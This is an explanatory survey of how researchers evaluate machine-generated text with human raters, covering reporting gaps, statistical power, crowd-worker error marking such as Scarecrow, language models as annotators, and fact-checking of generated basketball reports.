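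*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Of the papers with a human evaluation, 55% gave the number of raters, 18% described who they were, and 12.5% reported how well they agreed. A third included a statistical test. Typically, four raters judged 100 texts or sentences, but the number of items ranged from 2 to 5,400. The same group published a larger survey in 2021. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, it found statistical tests in 23% of papers and explicit hypotheses in 13%.

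Before running their story experiments, Karpinska and colleagues examined 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns, paraphrases and similar texts. Of these, 32 did not report worker qualifications, 35 did not report pay, 14 omitted the number of raters, and 6 omitted the number of texts. Every evaluation used English texts, but only 11 papers mentioned hiring from English-speaking countries or testing workers' English. Only one reported how long workers actually spent on the task.

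Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers from 2021 against 29 recommended practices and found that researchers followed 27% of them on average. That figure seems to count a practice as missing even when it didn't apply to the paper. Excluding those cases, the published totals give about 32%. Of the 48 papers that included a human evaluation, 28 described the raters, 10 discussed what background the task required, and one released the ratings.

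The details a paper reports or leaves out don't prove whether its evaluation was good or bad. Researchers may have trained their raters carefully but run out of space to explain it. Gehrmann and colleagues also gave credit for any reported significance test, even an unsuitable one.

### Undefined quality and fifteen kinds of fluency

Researchers also often fail to explain their criteria. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from two decades of specialist conferences on text generation. They found 478 evaluations, counting each criterion separately. In 279 of these the researchers did not define the criterion, in 311 they did not print the question they had asked, and in 98 they did not name what they were measuring.

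Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what each seemed to measure and found 204 names for 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, including grammar, readability, resemblance to human writing, and how good a text was in both form and content. "Quality" had five.

The exact figure of 15 is uncertain, because sorting the criteria took a lot of guesswork. In a test on ten other papers, nine of the researchers assigned criteria separately, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12). They revised their instructions afterwards but still needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper. Their difficulty is evidence that the papers were unclear.

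If researchers ask about "quality" without defining it, a rater who considers only the prose can reasonably give the Lake Baikal paragraph a 5. The researchers may then claim more than the ratings support. Gehrmann and colleagues found that in about half of the papers they surveyed, the abstract made claims about overall quality although the evaluation had measured something else.

Few of the questions raters answered required them to check facts. Howcroft and colleagues counted 39 evaluations of grammar, 29 of whether the content was correct according to the system's input, and only eight of whether it was correct according to an outside standard, such as facts about the world.

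### Criteria that raters merge

Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that combined two or more criteria, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. A rater who finds a text grammatical but hard to follow can give only one score, and two careful raters may weigh the criteria differently.

Raters may also merge criteria that the researchers kept apart. Van der Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which scores for different criteria correlated so strongly that the raters probably found them hard to distinguish. Similarly, the overall scores from Gillick and Liu's crowd workers followed their language scores. A researcher may then report that a new system is better in fluency, coherence and informativeness when raters gave it high scores on all three only because they liked its prose.

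Some correlation between scores for language and content is legitimate, because readers can't get much information from a garbled text. But the two can also vary independently. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2004 summarization competition in which language scores had almost no correlation with scores for how much of the source's meaning a summary covered, although good language was a precondition for high coverage. They also cite two studies in which raters distinguished criteria better when they judged each in a separate task. This costs more because raters have to read every text several times.

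Neither Howcroft and colleagues' 16 categories nor Gehrmann and colleagues' 29 practices cover whether raters had the source document, so these surveys can't show how often researchers didn't provide it. Without the source, raters can judge only whether a statement sounds plausible. Even with it, their answers to a broad question can depend partly on taste. In a 2019 study that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, people chose which sentences of a news article a summary should include, and a majority agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article.

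### What a hundred texts can detect

A power analysis is done before an evaluation to calculate how many texts are needed to detect a difference of a given size. None of the 48 human evaluations in Gehrmann and colleagues' survey included one. Nor did any of the 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Researchers seem to use about 100 texts mainly because other researchers do.

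Suppose one system makes a false statement in 10% of its texts and another in 20%. For a standard significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of texts needed from each system is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts that raters flag. If the raters find every faulty text, p₁ is 0.1, p₂ is 0.2 and n is 196. With only 100 texts from each system, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

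If the raters notice only 40% of the faulty texts, they flag 4% of one system's texts and 8% of the other's, and the number of texts needed from each system rises to about 550. With 100 texts from each, the chance of detecting the difference falls to 22%. Raters are much less likely to overlook a difference in grammar or style, so the same evaluation could easily find a significant difference in fluency but none in accuracy. A reader might conclude that the systems are equally accurate, although the evaluation was too small to show that.

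Researchers need more judgements to compare better systems, because good systems differ less often and in subtler ways. Gehrmann and colleagues cite Wei and Jia, who calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation would take 10,000 judgements from perfect raters.

### Repeating published evaluations

The missing details also make it hard to repeat an evaluation and check its result. A second team needs the original texts, the exact question and similar raters. Howcroft and colleagues often could not find the question, and only two of the papers in Gehrmann and colleagues' survey came with the system's outputs on the test data.

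Since 2021, researchers have tried to repeat human evaluations in a series of joint exercises. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth. An earlier paper by Belz and colleagues, which Mei and colleagues cite, names some of the obstacles in its title, *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*. Its subtitle refers to "the impossibility of assessing the reproducibility of previous human evaluations".

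Knowing every detail of an evaluation doesn't guarantee that repeating it will give the same result. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated their own evaluation on another day with new workers, the scores changed. If another team can't reproduce a finding, the original may have been wrong, the second team may have unknowingly changed something important, or both teams may have had too few reliable ratings.

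*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording a study's systems, raters, questions and experimental design. Its questions draw partly on Howcroft and colleagues' categories. Such forms help only if researchers fill them in accurately. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete conference checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely verify the answers.

### Raters who use language models

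Even a complete description of the raters may be wrong about who did the rating, because crowd workers may have used AI. A 2023 estimate put the share of Mechanical Turk workers who used AI at up to 46%. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, raters found 17.9% of survey answers suspicious. The second figure counts only what raters noticed, so it is not directly comparable with the first and does not show a decline.

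Workers' use of AI is harder to detect in ratings than in written answers, because a score contains no wording that might reveal a model's typical phrases. High agreement between workers does not rule out AI use, since those who paste a text into the same chatbot will probably get similar scores and may appear unusually reliable. Some models give higher scores to polished or longer text, and if workers rely on one of these, their ratings would also favour surface form.

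Few researchers describe precautions that might catch this. Mei and colleagues found that researchers mentioned filtering the data, for example with attention checks, in 6% of papers, and some other way of ensuring quality, such as training or a pilot study, in 22%. A chatbot could probably pass many attention checks. In 65% of the papers, the researchers did not say where they recruited their raters, so readers can't tell whether this problem is likely to apply.

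### The case for crowd ratings

The simplest argument for crowd workers is that they cost less. Wei and Jia's 10,000 judgements would cost $2,000 at the twenty cents a story that Karpinska and colleagues paid, and $300,000 at $30 a text for detailed fact-checking. But Wei and Jia's calculation assumes perfect raters, and crowd workers would need to make even more judgements to compensate for their errors.

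Gehrmann and colleagues cite an influential 2008 claim that a few crowd workers could replace a single expert. Averaging many ratings reduces random errors, such as a worker clicking the wrong number, but it doesn't remove errors that the raters share.

Crowd workers can be adequate raters when systems differ a lot. If an old system makes a false statement in half of its texts and a new one in a tenth, raters who notice 40% of the faulty texts will flag 20% and 4%. By the formula above, about 61 texts from each system are enough to detect that difference. This assumes that raters are equally likely to notice both systems' mistakes. If the new system also writes better prose, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would make its advantage look larger than it is.

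Van der Lee and colleagues argue that ordinary readers may be the right judges of text written for the general public. They cite a 1997 study in which experts' judgements predicted readers' responses only to a limited extent, and another in which experts varied so much that automatic scores were sometimes more reliable. They favour large groups of readers over a few experts, although they acknowledge that experts may find problems readers miss. This makes sense for judging whether a story is enjoyable or a letter is easy to follow, but a reader who approves of a leaflet with the wrong dose of a medicine may take that dose.

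The right choice of rater also depends on the criterion. A 2020 study of German summaries, which Gehrmann and colleagues cite, recommended experts for judging whether a summary was useful and whether it repeated itself. It found crowd workers suitable for other criteria, as long as researchers interpreted the results carefully.

Some errors blamed on crowd workers may come from the tasks they are given. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a review of language research on Mechanical Turk that found flawed, vague or insufficient instructions in 28% of studies and technical problems in about 25%. Workers rated 35% of requesters as paying poorly or very badly. Better instructions and pay might therefore improve crowd ratings.

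### Practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were reporting more about their raters but apparently less about the statistics:

| Survey | Papers | Published | Gave number of raters | Reported agreement | Reported statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Lee and colleagues | 89 | 2018 | 55% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Karpinska and colleagues | 45 | 2018–2020 | 69% | not given | not given |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 66 | 2021 | not given | 40% | 25% |
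| Mei and colleagues | 284 | 2024–2025 | 77% | 46% | 9% |

The surveys covered different kinds of papers and defined their categories differently. For instance, Gehrmann and colleagues' 40% includes validity checks other than agreement. The increase from 55% to 77% in the share of papers that gave the number of raters is probably real, because such papers are easy to count. The fall in statistics is less certain, because Mei and colleagues may have used the term more narrowly.

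Mei and colleagues surveyed only papers on systems that write longer texts, including 40 on dialogue and 26 on summarization. They checked each paper for 20 details about its human evaluation and expected most papers to give 15 or 16, but the median paper gave 7. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for raters or a reason for choosing the criteria, and 29% mentioned pay. Even papers on the same task often used different criteria. These figures are approximate, because the people who coded the papers agreed only moderately with the lead researchers on yes-or-no questions (a kappa of 0.51). *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, also found that researchers often don't make clear who did the annotation.

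Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for evaluation terms. Among papers with a human evaluation, the share that mentioned faithfulness rose from 1.7% in 2015 to 29.8% in 2025, while mentions of fluency and grammar declined. Mentions of error marking rose from 3.7% to 8.0%, but mentions of Likert ratings doubled to 28.7%. A word search can't show whether raters checked a text against its source, and some papers may have mentioned faithfulness without asking raters about it.

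Ehud Reiter, who has studied text generation for decades, wrote in *Future of NLG evaluation* (2026) that many experiments still used unsuitable data or metrics and that other researchers could not reproduce them.

Language models are also taking over some of the rating. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 14,171 papers and found that by 2025, more papers used language models as judges than used people. Schmidtová and colleagues instead counted 224 papers using model judges that year and over 650 using people. Their search matched only certain phrases, and they describe their counts as conservative. The search probably missed many model judges, since Mei and colleagues, who read their papers in full, found model judges in half of them.

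Researchers often use human ratings to check whether model judges are reliable. Mei and colleagues saw no clear improvement in how researchers documented the ratings they used for this purpose. If the raters overlooked false statements in fluent text, a model that overlooks the same statements will agree with the raters and appear accurate.

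## Crowd workers trained to mark errors word by word

A score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show whether the rater noticed a false statement. So for *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues trained Mechanical Turk workers to highlight faulty words and explain what was wrong with them. They named the method Scarecrow. Clark and colleagues had just found that untrained workers could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's.

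### How a worker marks a paragraph

Each task showed the first sentence of a news article from January 2020, followed by a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The paragraph was either the article's own continuation or one written by a language model. Workers knew that a person had written the first sentence but not where the paragraph came from.

To qualify, workers took a training course of one to two hours with a built-in test, for which they earned $40. Ten short marking exercises were worth 5 points each, ten multiple-choice questions were worth 3 each, and a full paragraph containing seven errors was worth 20. A worker who found five of the seven errors still got all 20 points. The pass mark was 90 out of 100.

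In the real task, a worker who noticed a fault followed these steps:

1. Highlight the smallest stretch of text that contains the fault, even if it is a single word.
2. Choose one of ten error types.
3. Rate the severity from 1 (it hardly matters) to 3 (it almost ruins the text).
4. Write a short reason.

For each paragraph, Dou and colleagues paid ten workers $3.50 each to mark errors. They chose that price so that workers would earn at least $15 an hour, but the median worker took only about three and a half minutes, which comes to $59 an hour. Each paragraph therefore cost $35 to mark, whereas Clark and colleagues paid 25 cents for each judgement of a text.

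These are the error types, with examples mostly from the training material:

| Error type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra or wrong words | "Emoticons" instead of "emotions" |
| Off-prompt | Text that ignores or contradicts the first sentence | Visits to the dentist in an article about dogs |
| Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | Poor service "or service that is bad" |
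| Self-contradiction | Statements that conflict with each other | A company will furlough staff but not cut their hours |
| Incoherent | Text that is confusing in some other way | A husband draws a map on cheese toast |
| Bad math | Wrong arithmetic or conversions | £1,000 converted to $18,868 |
| Encyclopedic | Facts the worker knows to be wrong | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan |
| Commonsense | Conflicts with everyday knowledge | A spa that sews dresses |
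| Needs Google | Claims the worker would have to look up | An unknown artist's home town |
| Technical jargon | Terms that require expertise | "Photovoltaic" |

Dou and colleagues call the last two types "reader issues", because the text may be correct. They told workers not to look anything up. A worker who didn't know the depth of Lake Baikal could therefore only mark the wrong figure as "Needs Google", and might have marked the correct figure the same way.

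Workers marked text as Needs Google far more often than they identified a false fact. In an average sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, with ten workers marking each, they made about 483 Needs Google marks and only 14 encyclopedic ones. They did catch errors of meaning that they could see in the text itself. One worker asked of a sports story, "How can they end up with a title if they lost in the finale?"

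The researchers chose the ten error types after pilot studies in which 30 workers marked 60 paragraphs, and included only problems that ordinary readers could recognise. They did not ask anyone to give the same paragraphs a single overall score, so the study can't show how many more errors workers find by marking than by scoring.

### Span coverage

To compare models, Dou and colleagues measured span coverage, the average share of a paragraph that workers mark with a given error type. If a paragraph has *n* words and worker *i* of *k* marks *m*ᵢ of them, then

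span coverage = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ) / (*k* × *n*)

Suppose three workers read the sixty words on Lake Baikal. One marks the five words "In winter the ferry stops" as a self-contradiction, another marks the whole twelve-word sentence, and the third marks nothing. Coverage for self-contradiction is (5 + 12 + 0) / (3 × 60), or about 9.4%. The total for all error types can exceed 100% because marks may overlap.

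The coverage measure combines how many errors a text has, how many workers notice them and how much text each worker highlights. A two-word error, such as a wrong depth, can add at most 3.3%, however serious it is, while a harmless digression could add 20%. Counting marks instead changes some of the findings. GPT-3 repeated itself more than smaller models by coverage, but no more often by count. Its repetitions were longer because it rephrased one idea over several sentences.

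### Which errors declined in larger models

The full collection has 1,308 paragraphs and 41,862 marks. Pay for the marking comes to about $45,700 at the published rate. The table shows the average number of marks, including reader issues, that each worker made per paragraph. The last GPT-3 row uses settings described below.

| Writer | Parameters | Paragraphs | Marks per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
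| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 81 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 81 | 3.8 |
| Grover, trained on news | 1.5 billion | 80 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, standard settings | 175 billion | 206 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, best settings | 175 billion | 51 | 2.7 |
| Journalists | n/a | 79 | 2.9 |

Encyclopedic, commonsense and incoherent errors declined as models got larger, though people still made the fewest. Off-prompt errors, bad math and grammar errors levelled off, with GPT-3 doing no better than models about a hundredth of its size. Self-contradiction and redundancy became more common in some of the larger models but were less common in human text. GPT-2 Small's text rarely contradicted itself, probably because it was so muddled that it contained hardly any claims to contradict.

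Model size may not be the only cause of these trends. GPT-3 also had different training data from GPT-2, and Grover, which was trained on news, made fewer errors of fact and common sense than GPT-2 XL, a model of the same size. Coverage measures only the errors that workers noticed. If GPT-3's false statements were more believable than GPT-2's, workers would have labelled fewer of them as encyclopedic errors, even if there were just as many.

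Human-written text received the most "Needs Google" and jargon marks, because real news is full of names, dates and figures. Counting these marks as errors would penalise journalists for being specific.

### What one worker finds and what ten find

Dou and colleagues concluded from their pilot studies that workers marked errors with high precision but low recall. They later measured both by comparing each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine.

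The last column below is a further calculation of the combined recall of ten workers, assuming they err independently. If one worker's recall is *r*, the combined recall is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰.

| Error type | Precision, one worker | Recall, one worker | Recall, ten workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Off-prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Needs Google | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
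| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Bad math | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Technical jargon | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

On these assumptions, ten workers would find nearly all the repetition and about 78% of the bad arithmetic, but only about a quarter of the wrong facts. Hiring more workers helps much less with wrong facts, because few workers have the knowledge to spot them.

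The last column is only an illustration, because nobody had a list of the real errors. An error that all ten workers overlooked does not count as a miss, so true recall may be lower. But when one worker raised a false alarm, everyone who rightly ignored it appears to have missed an error. Real workers also probably don't err independently.

Precision has the same weakness. If one worker out of ten knows that a date is wrong, the comparison treats that worker's mark as a false alarm. This may partly explain why precision was so low for commonsense and encyclopedic errors. The figure for grammar is surprising, given how often untrained workers mention grammar. Workers may have marked different small slips, or different words in the same slip, but the comparison requires them to mark the same words.

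Researchers can reduce the false alarms in pooled marks by accepting an error only if two or more workers mark it, but recall drops sharply. By the same calculation, ten workers would find 42% of the bad arithmetic instead of 78%, and 3% of the wrong facts instead of 26%. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes two sets of labels used in a 2025 competition on detecting false statements in model answers. One set included anything that at least one annotator had marked, and the other only what more than half had marked. With Scarecrow's workers, requiring a majority would keep only about 9% of repetitions, even though these are the easiest errors to find.

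Dou and colleagues reported high agreement between workers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98 for encyclopedic errors. But when one worker marked a word as an encyclopedic error, another agreed only 12% of the time. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) point out that the published alphas did not correct for chance. Workers leave almost every word unmarked, so they agree on most words automatically. With the correction, Goyal and colleagues got an average alpha of 0.14 for three workers chosen at random.

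### GPT-3 text with as few marks as human text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score and choosing among the high-scoring ones. Its settings control how much chance enters the choice. Dou and colleagues tried 14 combinations of settings for GPT-3, including a frequency penalty that discourages repetition:

new score = old score − α × *c*

Here *c* is the number of times the word has already appeared and α is the strength of the penalty. GPT-3 did worse than GPT-2 XL when it always took the highest-scoring word with no penalty. With α set to 1, the same method produced text with about as few error marks as the journalists' paragraphs, even when reader issues were not counted.

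To check whether GPT-3 really made no more errors than professional journalists, as this result suggests, one of the researchers carefully read 160 of the marks, ten for each of the eight error types in each kind of text. After weighting by how common each type was, the team estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text identified a real problem, compared with 9% on the human text. They had already excluded marks on stray links and advertisements in the web copies of the articles.

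About 48 of every 100 marks on GPT-3's text were real problems, compared with about 9 of every 100 on the journalists' text. Workers therefore made nearly twice as many false alarms per 100 marks on the human text, 91 against 52. They may have felt they ought to find something because they had just been trained and paid to look for errors.

The estimate depends on one person's judgement of a small sample, and it doesn't cover errors that no worker marked. Still, it undermines the idea that trained workers' marks usually identify real errors. They may do so in text as bad as GPT-2's, but newer models write better than GPT-3, so false alarms could easily outnumber real errors in their text. If so, counting marks is a poor way to compare newer models unless somebody checks the marks.

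### Marking longer texts

Goyal and colleagues used a similar method on book and film summaries that were 35 or 40 sentences long. Eleven Mechanical Turk workers qualified by marking two summaries. The researchers then compared their marks with experts' and sent each worker feedback. Three workers then marked each of 150 summaries, reading a few sentences at a time.

Many of the errors would confuse a reader without being false. One summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* mentioned Mr Lorry and Mr Darnay without saying who they were. Workers were good at spotting unexplained characters, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. They were much worse at spotting references to events that the summary had never described (0.31 and 0.17). They also tended to skip these references when the same passage had bad grammar, so obvious faults of form could distract even workers whose job was to mark both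 kinds of error.

In a separate task, three experienced workers scored 100 whole summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, and their agreement was low (alpha 0.19). Among the workers who marked errors, alpha was 0.69 for whether each short passage had a coherence error. Their agreement was probably higher both because a few sentences are easier to judge than 500 words and because they had more training.

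The coherence scores correlated at −0.34 with the number of language errors and −0.26 with the number of coherence errors. Raters seem to have given slightly more weight to language even though the question was about coherence, but the gap could be due to chance. Abrupt changes of scene, one of the most common coherence errors, had almost no relation to the scores.

Professional editors also agree more about particular passages than about a whole text. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, hired copy-editors through Upwork at $35 to $45 an hour to read news articles and short answers to search questions. The editors first said whether each text was "slop", meaning low-quality writing that seems to come from AI, and then marked its faults. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of one editor's marks overlapped with the other's. But they agreed on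 whether a text was slop at a rate close to chance, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11.

The editors' verdicts on news articles were mostly related to style, relevance and bias, while factual errors and poor structure best predicted their verdicts on short answers. So a professional's first impression of a news article may also depend more on how it reads than on whether it is true.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* considered error marking too complex for crowd workers and had three members of its own team do it instead.

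### Language models as annotators

Dou and colleagues used the workers' pooled marks to train RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to find errors. It found 82% of the repetition that workers had marked, compared with 35% for an individual worker, though many of its marks were false alarms. It found none of the arithmetic or encyclopedic errors.

Newer language models can mark errors from written instructions alone. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with crowd workers on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. Both the workers and the models could check the texts against that data. Of the 230 Prolific workers who took the qualifying test, 50 passed, and 45 of them went on to mark 1,200 texts.

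The study measured agreement by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score is 1 if two annotators mark exactly the same words with the same error types and 0 if their marks never overlap. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.33 with the crowd workers, or 0.46 if the type of error didn't have to match. GPT-4o reached 0.21. These scores are low, but the strongest models agreed with the workers about as well as two workers agreed with each other. Even the researchers' own marks on 12 of the texts had an average F1 of 0.44.

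Low agreement might mean that the models were wrong, that the workers were wrong, or that they had found different errors. Kasner and colleagues therefore judged a sample of marks on these texts without knowing whether a model or a worker had made them. They considered 52 of the models' 108 marks fully correct (48%) and 49 of the workers' 108 (45%). Some of the other marks identified a real problem but gave it the wrong type. Models and selected workers thus made mistakes at a similar rate in the errors they marked, but the check did not cover the errors they missed.

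Some of the models' mistakes were odd. One model claimed that the data had no wind speeds when the data did include them. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error but gave a reason that confirmed the passage was correct. But marking 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with crowd workers.

Other comparisons are less favourable to the models. In their study of hotel descriptions, Schmidtová and colleagues found an F1 of about 0.20 between two sets of human marks on the longer texts, but 0.07 between Google's Gemma 3 and one of those sets. On the shorter texts, the human figure was 0.11 and Gemma 3's was again 0.07. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) covers 70 language pairs and reports that no two annotators, human or machine, had an F1 above 0.36 for any error category. People generally agreed with each other more than with the models,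 although Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with a human annotator more than a second person did on mistranslations and on major errors.

Models may also find a different mix of errors than people do. According to *BooookScore* (2023), GPT-4's marks on book summaries were about as precise as people's, but it labelled far more of its marks as omissions, including some that fitted another type better. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guide as their copy-editors, but its marks rarely matched theirs, with precision and recall both below 0.15. This test required the exact characters to match, so the result isn't comparable with the 64% to 80% overlap among the editors.

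When models and people catch different errors, using both could find more than either alone. Even the model marks that Kasner and colleagues judged correct had only a 24% overlap with the workers' marks of the same type. The researchers suggest having a model mark the text first and a person correct its marks. This would save time, but the person would still have to read the unmarked sentences as carefully as before, and might be less likely to do so.

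## Sports reports checked fact by fact

Researchers can check most claims in a basketball report against published statistics, which makes it fairly easy to tell whether a worker was right to mark a claim as false. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three crowd workers check reports that software had written from a game's statistics. The workers found about 20 errors in each report of roughly 300 words.

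### Three workers and a box score

Three research groups built the systems and trained them on RotoWire, a collection of professional game reports. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced the collection in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* as a test for such systems. Each report comes with a box score, a table of what every player and team did in the game. Thomson and Reiter took seven reports generated by each system.

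Workers highlighted each error, corrected it if they could, and classified it as one of six types. The examples below come from a report that Thomson and Reiter pieced together from several systems' output to illustrate the method. It describes a game that the Memphis Grizzlies won 102–91 against the Phoenix Suns.

| Error type | What it covers | In the report | In the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Wrong figures, in digits or words | The Grizzlies led "59-42" at half-time | They trailed 46–52 |
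| Name | Wrong people, teams, places or days | "Monday" | Wednesday |
| Word | Any other wrong word | Marc Gasol was "leading the Grizzlies" with 18 points | Mike Conley scored 24 |
| Context | True words that mislead where they stand | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", right after Gasol's score | Thomas scored 15 for the Suns |
| Not checkable | Claims that workers can't check, or not quickly | Thomas's scoring average so far that season | Sources give no running average |
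| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | No example | |

The half-time score reads naturally because a team that wins by 11 points has often led at the break. A reader without the box score might even find the true score less believable. The error about Thomas is harder to catch, since a worker who looks up his points will find that 15 is correct, but the word "added" wrongly implies that he played for the Grizzlies.

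Thomson and Reiter asked whether statements were true in the real world, not whether the systems' data supported them. The systems had no data about upcoming games, so any next opponent they named was a guess, and a correct guess did not count as an error. This standard let workers use whatever basketball websites they knew, but the error count leaves out some statements the systems had no basis for making.

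Many early recruits spent little time on the task, so Thomson and Reiter limited it to workers with Amazon's "Masters" status and an American bachelor's degree. Applicants also had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 who tried, ten made no effort, four found too few errors, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball.

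All three workers checked every report, and Thomson and Reiter kept an error if at least two had found it. They decided by hand whether differing marks, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics", referred to the same error. In trials, using five workers instead of three made little difference.

Checking each report cost about $30, excluding about 30 minutes of a researcher's time. Three workers each earned $8 for 20 to 30 minutes' work, which came to $28.80 with Amazon's 20% fee. The total was roughly $1.50 for each error found, and less than the $35 that Scarecrow's ten workers cost for a much shorter paragraph.

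### How many errors the workers found

The 21 reports contained 418 errors, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words and 19 context errors. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter (2022) compared this round with two later ones, in which the same workers checked the same systems' reports on other games. The three rounds averaged about 20, 21 and 21 errors per report. All 90 reports contained errors, and few had under ten.

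Professional writers also make mistakes. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) had workers check 40 human-written reports from RotoWire. The workers found an average of 1.6 errors per report, excluding claims they could not check. One writer, for example, had reported 34 minutes of playing time as 43. The three systems averaged 16 to 23 errors per report by the same count.

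To keep the workers alert, Thomson and colleagues had also planted 355 simple errors in the human-written reports. Of these, 94% were found by at least two of the three workers assigned to the report. Scarecrow's workers rarely agreed on which facts were wrong, but they had been told not to look anything up. The basketball workers had the statistics, knew the sport and spent far longer on each text. The two studies can't show how much each of these advantages helped, but crowd workers can find wrong facts under conditions like these.

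For the computer-written reports, Thomson and colleagues estimated that each worker had a precision of 0.92 to 0.98 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.87. The recall figures are probably too high, because an error was listed only if at least two of the three workers had found it, so their average recall could hardly have fallen below two-thirds. The planted errors are a better test, although they were easier to find than many of the systems' own mistakes.

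### Earlier ratings of the same systems

Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, had already used crowd workers to evaluate two of the three systems, including their own. Workers compared pairs of reports on 30 games and chose the better one for grammar, coherence (ease of reading and natural ordering) and conciseness. A system's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as best minus the percentage they chose it as worst. In a separate task, workers counted the facts in individual sentences that the box score contradicted.

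| Writer | Contradicted facts per sentence | Grammar | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writers | 0.28 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| Template | 0.21 | −0.9 | −4.9 | 1.3 |
| Wiseman and colleagues' system | 1.09 | −4.2 | −4.9 | −6.4 |
| Puduppully and colleagues' system | 0.90 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

The template fills in eight standard sentences with figures from the box score, so its reports are accurate but monotonous. Workers found Puduppully and colleagues' system significantly more coherent, although it contradicted the data about four times as often. Their judgment was reasonable because the question was about ease of reading, but a developer who chose between the two systems by coherence would pick the less accurate one. Workers didn't rate overall quality, so the study can't show how they would have weighed accuracy against style.

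*Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) later compared newer systems in a similar way. Raters found no significant difference in coherence between a new system's basketball reports and those written by humans, or between the new system's reports and those from the most recent of Thomson and Reiter's three systems, which made about ten times as many factual errors as the human writers. The raters judged reports on only 20 games, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in coherence.

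### A competition to find cheaper methods

Developers had mostly measured accuracy with software that extracts simple facts from a report and looks them up in the data. Systems scored above 90% by this method. When Thomson and Reiter tested the software against the errors their workers had listed, it caught only 34% of wrong numbers and 39% of wrong names, and it could not detect the other types of error.

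They then organised a competition for better methods, which Thomson and Reiter (2021) describe in *Generation Challenges*. Four teams received 60 checked reports to develop their methods, then 30 new reports containing 622 known errors.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 0.76 | 0.69 |
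| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Laval University, software alone | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Eurecom | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Laval's software highlighted suspicious words, and one person then marked the actual errors. This raised recall from 0.50 to 0.84, so the person must have found many errors that the software missed, as well as rejecting most of its false alarms. Thomson and Reiter report that this process was much quicker than their own method, but they don't give a time.

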